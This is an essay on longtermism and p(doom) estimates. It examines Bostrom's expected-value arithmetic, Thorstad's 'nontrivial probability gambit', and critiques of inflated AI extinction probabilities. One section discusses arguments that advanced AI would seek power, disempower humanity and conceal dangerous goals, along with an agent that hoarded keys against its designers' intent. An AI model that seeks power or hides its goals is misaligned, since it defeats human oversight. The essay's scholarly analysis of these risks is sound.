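# Do Longtermist Stakes Inflate Small Probabilities of AI Extinction?

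## Extinction probabilities, stakes and expected value

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its defenders often point to human extinction, because extinction this century would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent every later generation. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a more demanding version, strong longtermism, on which the far-future effects of present actions are the most important thing about them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one possible cause of extinction, and people who worry about it commonly estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, known informally as p(doom).

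Critics distrust these numbers because they suspect that believing extinction would destroy an enormously valuable future makes people reluctant to round a tiny probability of it down towards zero. Defenders answer that the value of the future matters when deciding how to respond to a risk but doesn't affect the risk's probability. Some philosophers think instead that when a claim involves such vast stakes, that is itself a reason to assign it a lower probability. Others think it is acceptable to ignore very small probabilities when making decisions, however high the stakes.

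A credence is how likely a person thinks something is, as a number between 0 and 1. For example, Rebus Community's textbook chapter *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* gives a credence of 0.5 to the proposition that the number of people now living on Earth is odd, because almost nobody has an opinion on it. A reported probability is the number a person states in a survey or conversation, and it may differ from their credence. Credence can also differ from the probability that the person's evidence supports. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, calls the first subjective probability and the second evidential probability.

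Extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe also includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential without extinction. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of an authoritarian state that uses superintelligent AI to dominate the world and then fixes its ideology in place for as long as civilisation lasts. Because existential catastrophe includes extinction, its probability is at least as high, and an accurate estimate of it can seem too high to a reader who takes it as an estimate of extinction.

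Stakes are how much better or worse things would be if an event happened. Expected value combines stakes with probability by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one in a hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives. In the standard theory of rational choice, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), one function assigns numbers to consequences, a separate function assigns probabilities, and the two are combined only when expected value is calculated.

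### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known multiplication of this kind is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom started from an estimate that a technologically mature civilisation could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives (a 1 followed by 52 zeros), compared with the roughly 10^10 people alive today. He then supposed that the estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right. If the other 99 per cent is counted as zero lives, the expected number of future lives is 0.01 × 10^52, or 10^50.

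Next comes a very small reduction in the risk of losing them, one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. A billionth of a billionth is 10^-18, and a percentage point is 10^-2, so the reduction is 10^-20. Multiplying gives

10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 expected lives.

Bostrom describes the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20. A reader noticed the discrepancy and posted *help me understand this expected value calculation* on a discussion forum, where a reply confirmed that the stated inputs give 10^30. The published figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion. The error does not change the conclusion, because 10^20 lives is still ten billion times the present population of the world.

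Writers still use the figure of 10^52 future people. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) starts from it in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad. In a passage that Thorstad (2025) quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the blogger gives the figure only a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. Even then, reducing the risk by 10^-20 would add 10^28 lives in expectation.

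The tiny number in Bostrom's calculation is the amount by which an action reduces the risk of extinction. The calculation doesn't specify the probability of extinction itself, which could be 10 per cent or one in a billion. But that probability limits the possible reduction, because no action can remove more risk than there is. If p is the probability that AI causes extinction, f the fraction of that risk an action removes, and N the expected number of future lives, then the action saves p × f × N lives in expectation.

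Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1 per cent of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen, so f is 0.01. For N they use 10^24 as their main estimate, 10^18 as a low one, and 10^14 for a future in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Their near-term benchmark is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 250,000 lives for $1 billion. They put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent or more. In the table, that probability falls while their other figures stay the same.

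| Probability of AI extinction | Lives saved if N = 10^14 | Lives saved if N = 10^18 | Lives saved if N = 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 10^9 | 10^13 | 10^19 |
| 1 in a million | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^16 |
| 1 in a billion | 10^3 | 10^7 | 10^13 |

Only the bottom left entry falls short of the bednets. At 10^14 future lives, spending on AI is the better buy only if the probability of extinction is above about 1 in 4 million, a threshold people could plausibly argue about. At 10^24 lives the threshold is 1 in 40 quadrillion, and nobody can tell by reflection whether the probability of AI extinction is above or below that. On the larger estimates of the future, someone who puts the probability at one in a million gets the same advice as someone who puts it at one in a billion. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) generalises from Bostrom's passage, which he says seems to favour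 the long shot "no matter how small the probability". Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, warns against the same way of thinking in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), where he describes an argument that the future is so vast that "we can basically ignore the probability".

The size of the probability still matters when longtermists choose between extinction risks, which the comparison with bednets hides. An action against a one in a billion risk is worth a thousandth as much as the same action against a one in a million risk. When a longtermist compares reducing AI risk with reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic, the same N appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the probability of each disaster and how much a given sum of money can lower it. Someone with a fixed budget for preventing extinction therefore has a strong reason to want accurate small probabilities,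 even if the decision to have that budget was insensitive to them.

The multiplication also rests on premises that people can reject. Wilkinson names three: that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, that the outcome with the greater total of such value is better, and that the better of two risky options is the one with the higher expected value. Bostrom also makes an empirical assumption. He credits an action today with every future life, which makes sense only if humanity survives later dangers as well as the present one. Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of the future without that assumption. If every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which at a risk of 20 per cent is four centuries' worth. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so eliminating it gains only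 the value of one century. To reach astronomical values, one has to suppose that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports this. If he is right, the entries on the right of the table are much too large, and the probability of extinction matters considerably more to the decision than they suggest.

### What "inflated" can mean

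Suppose someone puts the probability of AI extinction at 5 per cent, and a critic replies that the number is inflated. The critic could mean that the person's credence is higher than the evidence supports. The obvious way to prove this is to work out what probability the evidence does support and show that it is lower. That is feasible for asteroids, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that AI extinction has no comparable past record and no reliable theory to calculate from. They mean this as a criticism of people who give high numbers, but it also leaves the critic with no correct figure to compare with the 5 per cent. A more promising, indirect test is to give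 people the same evidence with different stakes attached and see whether their credences change.

A different accusation is that people report a higher probability than they believe. Someone might have a sensible credence of 1 per cent but say 5 per cent in public. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a motive, writing that claiming a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal identity and commitment within the AI safety community. They give no measurements, and experiments on how people form beliefs would not settle the point, since the beliefs themselves may be reasonable. A test would have to compare what the same people say in public and in private, or with and without a reason to be accurate.

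Some people may also have a floor, a number such as 1 per cent that they refuse to go below for anything they regard as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and reports it accurately, except that anything under 1 per cent is reported as 1 per cent. This forecaster would be flawless on elections but would overstate a one in a million risk ten thousandfold. Asking the same person about rare events whose probability is fairly well known can reveal a floor. For example, Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for a collision with an asteroid of ten kilometres or more in the next hundred years. Someone who answers 1 per cent to that question probably has a floor, and their 1 per cent for AI then carries little information. However, a floor at 1 per cent cannot explain an answer of 10 per cent.

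Lastly, a group's average estimate can be too high even if none of its members inflated their own. Suppose 900 people put the probability of AI extinction at 0.1 per cent and 100 put it at 10 per cent, for an average of about 1.1 per cent. If 50 of the worried people and 10 of the others take up work on AI safety, the average in a survey of the new field will be above 8 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Greaves and MacAskill expect this kind of selection in surveys of people who chose to work on existential risk, but little or none among AI researchers in general. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it among AI researchers too, because they think a belief that AI can change the world is a main reason for entering the field. Asking members about their reasoning will not reveal this selection. Detecting it requires learning what they thought before they joined, or surveying people who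 stayed away.

Even if an estimate is inflated in one of these ways, the stakes may not be the cause. A person might overestimate the danger from AI because of films, or because a trusted friend does. The longtermist version of the complaint also requires that the estimate would have been lower if the person, or the people who joined the group, had thought less was at stake.

### Rounding down in belief and in decisions

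People can round a small probability down to zero in belief, by setting their credence to zero, or in decisions, by keeping a credence of, say, one in a billion and stating it if asked, but ignoring the possibility when choosing what to do. Greaves and MacAskill mention an everyday example of about that size, the reduction in the risk of death from wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive. A driver who doesn't wear the belt may have ignored the risk when deciding, without believing that a fatal crash is impossible.

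Rounding down in belief is the more drastic of the two. Under the ordinary rule for revising probabilities, a new credence is the old one multiplied by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so a credence of zero stays at zero. If a person had zero credence in AI extinction, no warning sign, however alarming, could raise it. Wilkinson makes a related point about the opposite outcome, that it would be wildly overconfident to give zero probability to humanity surviving into the remote future. He also describes a view on which zero is sometimes right. If a person's evidence includes everything they know, and they know that some bizarre event will never happen, then its probability on their evidence is zero. Part of the disagreement about AI extinction is whether anyone has such knowledge.

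So a longtermist who declines to assign extinction a probability of zero may just be avoiding overconfidence, and a critic who says that the risk is too small to bother with may accept the longtermist's estimate. They disagree about the probability only if the critic also thinks it should be lower.

The charge that longtermists inflate small probabilities is aimed at two groups. The first argues openly from tiny probabilities, as Bentham's Bulldog does with a reduction in risk of 10^-20. The question for this group is whether there is enough evidence to support even the tiny number, and Thorstad complains that such writers assign "nontrivial" probabilities to bold claims about the future without offering substantial new evidence for them. The second group uses probabilities that are not tiny. Many current estimates of the danger from AI are 1 per cent or more, and Lewis reports that most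 people who work on AI safety do not think the risk remote. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent risk means an expected loss of 80 million lives, even without Bostrom's 10^52 future lives. Critics of this group therefore have to make a partly historical claim, that the number was once tiny, or would have been on the evidence alone, and that the thought of what extinction would destroy helped to raise it.

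## The charge that high stakes keep small probabilities from being rounded down

If humanity's future is as large as the higher estimates suggest, almost any probability of extinction from AI makes preventing it a better use of money than malaria bednets. A longtermist who argues from those estimates therefore needs to show only that the probability is not negligible, not that extinction is likely. Hardly anyone will insist that the probability is negligible, given how little people know about future technology.

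When someone then asks for a number, 1 per cent is a natural answer because it is the smallest whole percentage and sounds like a concession to the sceptic. But it is ten thousand times as high as one in a million, and under Bayes' rule, raising an estimate that far requires evidence about ten thousand times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Two positive results from independent medical tests, each wrong only 1 per cent of the time, would be about that strong. Critics complain that nobody asks for such evidence, because both probabilities lead to the same advice.

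The longtermist can then drop the far future from the argument and still use the 1 per cent to ask for drastic action, since a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is alarming in itself. If the critics are right, this is a kind of cheating, because people agreed to the number when its exact size didn't matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that such numbers easily pass as small. They imagine a reader asking why it matters whether policymakers believe the risk is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, since both seem low. They answer that 1 per cent of billions of lives is enough to justify spending far more on AI risk, or even stopping AI development. They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan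 and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad's December 2025 essay, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, argues in detail against going from a "not negligible" probability to a comfortably large one. He thinks longtermism depends on several claims that are antecedently implausible, meaning that someone who had not yet heard the arguments should give them a low credence. He also thinks the evidence for these claims is insufficient to raise that credence by much. Some longtermists, he says, dispute neither point but reply that the claim surely deserves some nontrivial probability, such as 1 per cent, and that 1 per cent is enough with so much at stake. Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit.

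One of Thorstad's examples comes from Bentham's Bulldog, who suggests that a future civilisation might learn to double its number of happy minds with every fixed increase in energy. That could produce populations as large as 2 to the power of a quadrillion. The blogger wouldn't bet on this, but points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would push the expected number of future people far above 10^52. The arithmetic is correct, since the population has about 300 trillion digits and dividing it by a trillion removes only twelve of them. The example also shows why Thorstad objects, because no probability a person would naturally think of would change the conclusion.

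His main objection is that anyone can use the gambit for any future they imagine. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. An old reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes believers, and that this god deserves some probability too. Thorstad calls the exchange of such possibilities the naming game, and adds some of his own. In the "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. In the "time of Carol", a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. The sensible answer is that these stories are implausible, not that a kindly dictator might balance Carol, and Thorstad would put the probability of the carols below 10^-100. But someone who answers this way is comparing how plausible different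 futures are, which the gambit was supposed to make unnecessary.

Thorstad also has a mathematical reason for expecting most such probabilities to be tiny. The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1 per cent or more. People can describe far more than a hundred detailed, incompatible versions of the next billion years, so nearly all of these must have a probability well below 1 per cent. Thorstad concludes that anyone who gives a particular one a higher probability has to argue for it.

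### The time of perils

He mostly has in mind the time of perils hypothesis, the assumption discussed in *High risk, low reward* that existential risk is high now but will soon fall for good. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he used a medical example to show why longtermists need it. A 34-year-old man with cancer will accept a gruelling treatment for an even chance of survival, because he could live for decades more. At 95 he might refuse it, since he would gain only a year or two. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it resembles the older patient, because surviving this century would gain it only about four more on average. The astronomical numbers depend on humanity being like the younger patient.

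Thorstad breaks the necessary version into four claims: the risk is 10 to 20 per cent this century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. The fall must come fairly soon, because at 20 per cent a century humanity has only about a 1 in 400 chance of lasting 27 centuries. He finds it odd that people who blame the present danger on increasingly powerful technology expect the danger to fall so sharply while technology keeps improving. The usual explanation is that an advanced AI, if humans survive its arrival, would protect them from everything else. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that the longest written defence of this he could find was a forum comment of a paragraph or two.

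In October 2025, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell used the time of perils as an example in his essay *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, which Thorstad quotes as an instance of the gambit. Chappell was criticising the habit of choosing the most credible picture of the future and calculating from that picture alone. If you are 99 per cent confident that an action is worth 1 unit of value, but give a 1 per cent chance to a model on which it is worth a million, its expected value is about 10,001 units. Almost all of that comes from the model you think is probably wrong. Chappell saw the mistake of relying on a single picture in Thorstad's own *High risk, low reward*, which judges the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and then casts doubt on the overwhelming importance of preventing extinction. A hypothesis that is probably false could still have a 10 per cent chance of being true,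 and if preventing extinction would have astronomical value under that hypothesis, a tenth of that value is still astronomical.

Chappell says this conclusion fails if some equally weighty possibility points in the opposite direction, and also for anyone who sincerely gives the high-stakes model a vanishingly small credence. He says he would reject Pascal's mugging for the second reason. In that thought experiment, a stranger promises him absurdly vast rewards in exchange for his wallet.

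Chappell therefore replied to Thorstad that the essay had never argued for 1 per cent, and that the figure was illustrative and enough for readers whose starting credences were near his. He added that sceptics have a burden of proof too. On Chappell's reading, Thorstad assumes that humans will not settle other star systems within two thousand years, which is itself a bold prediction about technology. Chappell calls it "just stacking the deck" to treat one's own starting point as correct until the other side produces extensive arguments. Thorstad answered that academic readers already know how uncertainty affects expected value, and that he had left his own probability out of the paper because he had not given adequate grounds for one.

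Chappell is right that showing the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely does not defeat the longtermist argument. On an expected value calculation, a critic has to show that the hypothesis is extremely unlikely. Chappell is also right that his essay did not derive the 1 per cent from the stakes. But the essay gives no reason to accept that figure, so it cannot persuade a reader who thinks the right one is 10^-15. When he writes that "even just a 1% chance" is enough, a casual reader could easily take 1 per cent to be the lowest figure a reasonable person might hold.

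Thorstad shows that specific claims about the far future start out with low probabilities, but he has more trouble showing how low the probability of this one is. Suppose someone gives each of his four parts a 30 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The probability of all four is then about 0.8 per cent, close to Chappell's illustration. To get down to 10^-15, each part would need a chance of about 1 in 5,600, which seems very confident for a claim like "the risk will fall within a few centuries". A commenter on Thorstad's essay also pointed out that the time of carols is a poor comparison, because risk could fall in many ways and people want it to fall and will work towards that, whereas nobody is working towards compulsory carols.

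Another commenter, replying to Chappell, asked whether the risk has to fall so steeply. If the risk in the Nth century is 1/N, it declines gently and the expected length of the future is still infinite. But the expected length grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on, the chance of surviving N centuries is 4/(N + 4). The expected number of centuries survived over the next billion years is then about 58, out of a possible ten million. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, it is four. To reach the larger figures, a longtermist needs either a faster fall in risk or centuries that grow much more valuable, for instance because humans settle other planets. Thorstad is right that both are substantial claims.

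His last point is that each use of the gambit weakens the longtermist case. Treating a claim as 1 per cent likely, when the whole value of an action depends on it, divides that value by a hundred. At a 0.1 per cent probability of AI catastrophe and with 10^24 future people, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $1 billion spent on AI safety saves 10^19 lives in expectation, against 250,000 if spent on bednets. AI safety stays ahead after six separate concessions of this kind but falls behind after a seventh. With 10^18 future people it falls behind after four, and with 10^14 after two. Thorstad calls this shedding zeroes, and notes that Bentham's Bulldog used the gambit again within three days, to defend acting on tiny probabilities. The longtermist can afford fewer concessions if the case has to override other moral duties, since AI spending must then be much better than the alternative,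 not just slightly better.

### The evidence about AI itself

The time of perils hypothesis is about how much survival would be worth, not whether AI is likely to kill everyone, so a person could reject it and still give AI extinction a probability of 20 per cent. Thorstad names near-term AI risk as another claim with the same two weaknesses, but he makes the detailed case elsewhere.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that advanced AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. Its defenders usually start by observing that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have a reason to acquire it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this shows how far an AI system would go to get it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a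 bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Researchers have found AI systems pursuing goals that their designers did not intend. In one case, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys and hoarded them while ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that such systems were very simple, and that modern language models understand what people want far better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused, and gave the moral reasons one would hope for. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but what a chatbot says about a hypothetical case is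 weak evidence of how a more capable system would act over months of unsupervised work. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to conceal them.

If the leading arguments fail, people should stay near the credence they had before hearing them, which need not be one in a million. They disagree about that starting credence too. When Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad how much of his dispute with longtermists was about starting credences, he said "all of it". He said that after an hour's conversation both sides usually agree that there is little evidence, but then he calls the claims crazy, they call them plausible, and neither has any more reasons to give.

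His own estimate is surprisingly far above 10^-15. The hosts reminded him that, when asked about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, he had said that he would go a couple of orders of magnitude lower if forced to choose. That is about 1 in 600 for all causes together, much lower than most longtermists would say. If all of that risk were extinction, the expected loss would still be more than 13 million people now alive.

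### A general 1 to 5 per cent

Some people are suspicious of every detailed story in which AI kills everyone, but still give the outcome a few per cent overall. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against this combination. According to the essay, the "low percent x-risk" community treats the fact that bad things have happened before as a guarantee of at least a 1 or 5 per cent chance of something unprecedented and vastly worse. The essay argues that an outcome that is common on a small scale can be practically impossible on a large one. For example, the probability that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion.

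The coins behave this way because each flip is independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that all the coins are two-headed, the probability of 40 heads is at least 1 per cent. Whether AI disasters resemble fair coins or two-headed ones depends on whether the safeguards would fail separately or all for the same reason, and many copies of one AI system would share its faults.

The essay has a better example in large random networks. A network with sparse connections almost certainly has no route that visits every point exactly once. As connections are added, the probability of such a route rises from near 0 to near 1 within a narrow range. The essay infers that the probability of an event in a large, complex system is usually close to 0 or close to 1. Even if that is true of the world, we can't infer from it which side of the threshold the world is on. Someone who is 97 per cent sure that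 we are on the safe side should have a credence in disaster of about 3 per cent, the sort of number the essay objects to.

The essay argues from history that we are on the safe side, because past scientific and industrial revolutions changed the world more than AI had at the time of writing, and all of them ran into diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence. This argument does address the probability, but it rests on few cases and on a picture of AI that is going out of date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research.

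A reader in the low-percentage group defended it in a comment. This reader gives a small probability to each of several scenarios, such as a powerful agent trained on the wrong goal or a madman who deliberately builds a destructive system, and adds them up. The method is sound. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios at 0.1 per cent each come to 2 per cent, so a person can consistently doubt every one of them and still accept the total. But the same reader wondered whether the small numbers came from arguments about the scenarios or from a reluctance ever to write zero. If the right figure for each was one in a million, the total would be 1 in 50,000, and a habit of writing 0.1 per cent would have raised it a thousandfold. Adding up scenarios still leaves the evidence for each one missing, and this is harder to notice because the individual numbers are smaller.

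Thorstad suspects that the general worry came first and the scenarios later. Researchers have looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and found that each is unlikely to kill everyone. Concern has meanwhile settled on AI and engineered pandemics, about which there is much less evidence. He calls this shift regression to the inscrutable. In the interview he illustrated it with a book of 50 sentences. If you know that one sentence is false and you verify 49 of them, the last must be false. Without that knowledge, verifying 49 should make you more confident in the fiftieth. Thorstad thinks nobody has independent grounds for believing that the total risk is high, so each danger that turns out to be small should lower our estimates for the rest. Such findings should lower them somewhat, but evidence about volcanoes has very little bearing on AI.

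### Selection, identity and Pascal's wager

Most of the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give for suspecting inflated estimates have nothing to do with stakes. They suspect that AI researchers are selected for their faith in AI's power, and think colleagues then reinforce it. They describe the AI safety community as insular and its echo chamber as potentially deafening. Forecasters may not be neutral either, since many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about extinction. Someone with a high p(doom) may also be more inclined to take up forecasting. In most subjects, events would correct the bias. Election forecasters who always favoured incumbents, for example, would be shown to be wrong after a few elections. Extinction forecasts can't be corrected this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people largely keep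 the beliefs they arrived with.

Thorstad also concludes that when members of a community all shift their views at once, and by orders of magnitude, about what will kill everyone, they are talking each other into positions and treating speculation as evidence. That could inflate their estimates, but any shared enthusiasm could do the same, even when little is at stake.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the stakes in terms of Pascal's wager. They write that some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent every future life, which makes it everyone's top priority at all times, however improbable it is. They say this idea strongly influences the AI safety community and convinces some members that AI risk should come first. This may well explain people's priorities, but it is a less convincing explanation of their probability estimates, because someone who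 reasons this way can act on a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction without believing the chance is 10 per cent. At most, the wager leaves people without a reason to check their estimates.

High stakes could even weaken the selection effect. Suppose people who care only about the present generation would move into AI safety if they thought the risk was at least 10 per cent, and longtermists would do so at 0.1 per cent. A field that recruited through longtermism would then contain many people with low estimates, and its average estimate would be lower than that of a field that recruited only people concerned with the present generation. So a high average among AI safety workers is some evidence that people join the field because of their beliefs about the risk, but it doesn't show that longtermism is responsible.

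Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the reasons for overestimation because, they say, people who want governments to restrict freedom have to justify the numbers they rely on. That is a fair way to assign the burden of proof in politics. It would be a mistake to apply it to belief, since someone trying to find the right probability has as much reason to worry about guessing too low as too high.

Since then they have said less about bias and more about what governments should require before acting. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes predictions without quantifying probabilities and recommends that policymakers make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. The AI Futures Project, which expects far more dramatic progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It objected, among other things, to setting some dangers aside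 as merely speculative. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated ones. Someone could accept that principle and still put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent.

Other recent critics focus on the lack of data. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and that experts often give their best guesses instead. He accepts that these guesses may be the best evidence available, and recommends other ways for policymakers to handle uncertainty. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to a post by the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.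 She argues that the percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. Axios reports that inside an AI lab a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, some of these figures do not reflect precise credences, and outsiders will read them too literally.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, comes closer to the charge about stakes. He uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard's probability, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. In arguments about AI extinction, he notes, the exposure is every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out, while the hazard is just "AI", which people use to mean many different things. He objects that these arguments combine the largest term in the product, exposure, with a vague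 account of the danger. But the formula treats probability and exposure as separate terms, so a larger exposure does not raise the hazard's probability.

Critics now have to deal with estimates of AI extinction that are far too high to come from refusing to round down a probability like one in a million. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), a long-standing sceptic, criticises the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the probability at between one in five and one in three. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction is in the next decade, said 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. None of them gave a figure like one in a sextillion and appealed to the size of the future. These answers show that the field as a whole does not rely on minuscule probabilities.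 They do not show that the large ones are sound, because people whose credences were inflated would give the same answers.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because the stakes are so high and he doesn't know how worried to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. He treats the stakes as a reason to investigate and doesn't derive a probability from them.

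Gowers also admits that he avoided the subject for some time because, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years, he would have to try hard to prevent it or be unable to look his young grandson in the face. He compares this to deciding long ago not to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. The critics suppose that high stakes make people hold on to a probability they ought to round down, but for Gowers the stakes were a reason not to find out whether the probability was high.

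## The reply that stakes bear on action and not on belief

Defenders of longtermism reply that how bad an event would be is a separate question from how likely it is. The badness matters when someone decides what to do about the risk. A longtermist can therefore think that extinction would prevent 10^24 future lives and still give it the same probability as a well-informed person who cares only about the present.

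Suppose a house and a garden shed each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching fire in a given year, and a smoke alarm costs $20 a year. In the shed, an alarm would save $2,000 worth of tools if there were a fire, so it is worth $2 a year on average and the owner shouldn't buy one. In the house, it would save $200,000 worth of property, so it is worth $200 a year, even before counting the people asleep upstairs. The owner can sensibly buy an alarm only for the house while believing that both buildings are equally likely to burn. Storing more valuable things in the shed could justify an alarm there too, without changing the chance of a fire.

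The stakes change the lowest probability at which the alarm is worth having. This threshold is the alarm's cost divided by what it would save, which is 1 in 100 for the shed and 1 in 10,000 for the house. Someone who says that a 1 in 1,000 risk is "too high" for the house but not for the shed is comparing the risk with these thresholds, but can easily sound as if they are saying the risk is higher for the house.

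Sober argues in *Evidence and Value Freedom* that the consequences of believing something can sometimes be evidence that it is true. If a careful doctor prescribes a drug only when she thinks it is safe, news that her patients benefited is evidence that the drug was safe. By contrast, some people would lead happier lives if they believed in God, but they would get that benefit whether or not God exists, so it is not evidence either way.

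Sober then argues that we can't learn anything new about a probability from such consequences. Suppose someone says we had better believe AI is dangerous, because everyone could die if we wrongly believe it is safe. A false alarm does harm too, so whether this is good advice depends on how likely AI is to be dangerous. We would have to know that probability before we could accept the advice, so we can't learn it from the advice. If the advice were good whatever the probability, we couldn't learn the probability from it either.

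He allows an exception for an infallible guru who tells people what to do without explaining why. If the guru recommended an alarm for the shed, the owner could infer that the chance of fire was above 1 in 100. A recommendation for the house would show only that it was above 1 in 10,000. A recommendation is therefore weaker evidence of a high probability when there is more to lose. With a threshold as low as Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 40 quadrillion, a longtermist's preference for AI safety over bednets is hardly any evidence that the risk is high.

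### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that detonating the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves that question.

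Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He imagined that tests on samples make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus and that a batch of roller skate ball bearings is sound. We might use the bearings and reject the vaccine. But the claim about the vaccine doesn't specify what anyone will do with the vaccine. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child should require more confidence than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim for both will give at least one the wrong answer, and always using the doctor's stricter standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give both the same probability and let each decide.

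An estimate of the probability of AI extinction could work the same way. A longtermist and a person who cares only about those now alive could take the same figure from a forecaster and spend very different amounts in response. If the forecaster had done the job properly, neither could tell from the figure how much the forecaster cared about future generations.

Jeffrey applied the same idea to arguments with a large prize. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates admits that he may not have shown that inquiry leads to knowledge, but says that we will be better people if we inquire anyway. Jeffrey assigned made-up utilities to this choice, with knowledge worth 1,000, that make inquiry rational even if the chance of success is as low as 1 in 1,000. He noted that "faith" in such arguments, including Pascal's, means commitment to a line of action rather than intellectual acceptance of a thesis.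 A person could likewise spend a career on AI safety while thinking that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone.

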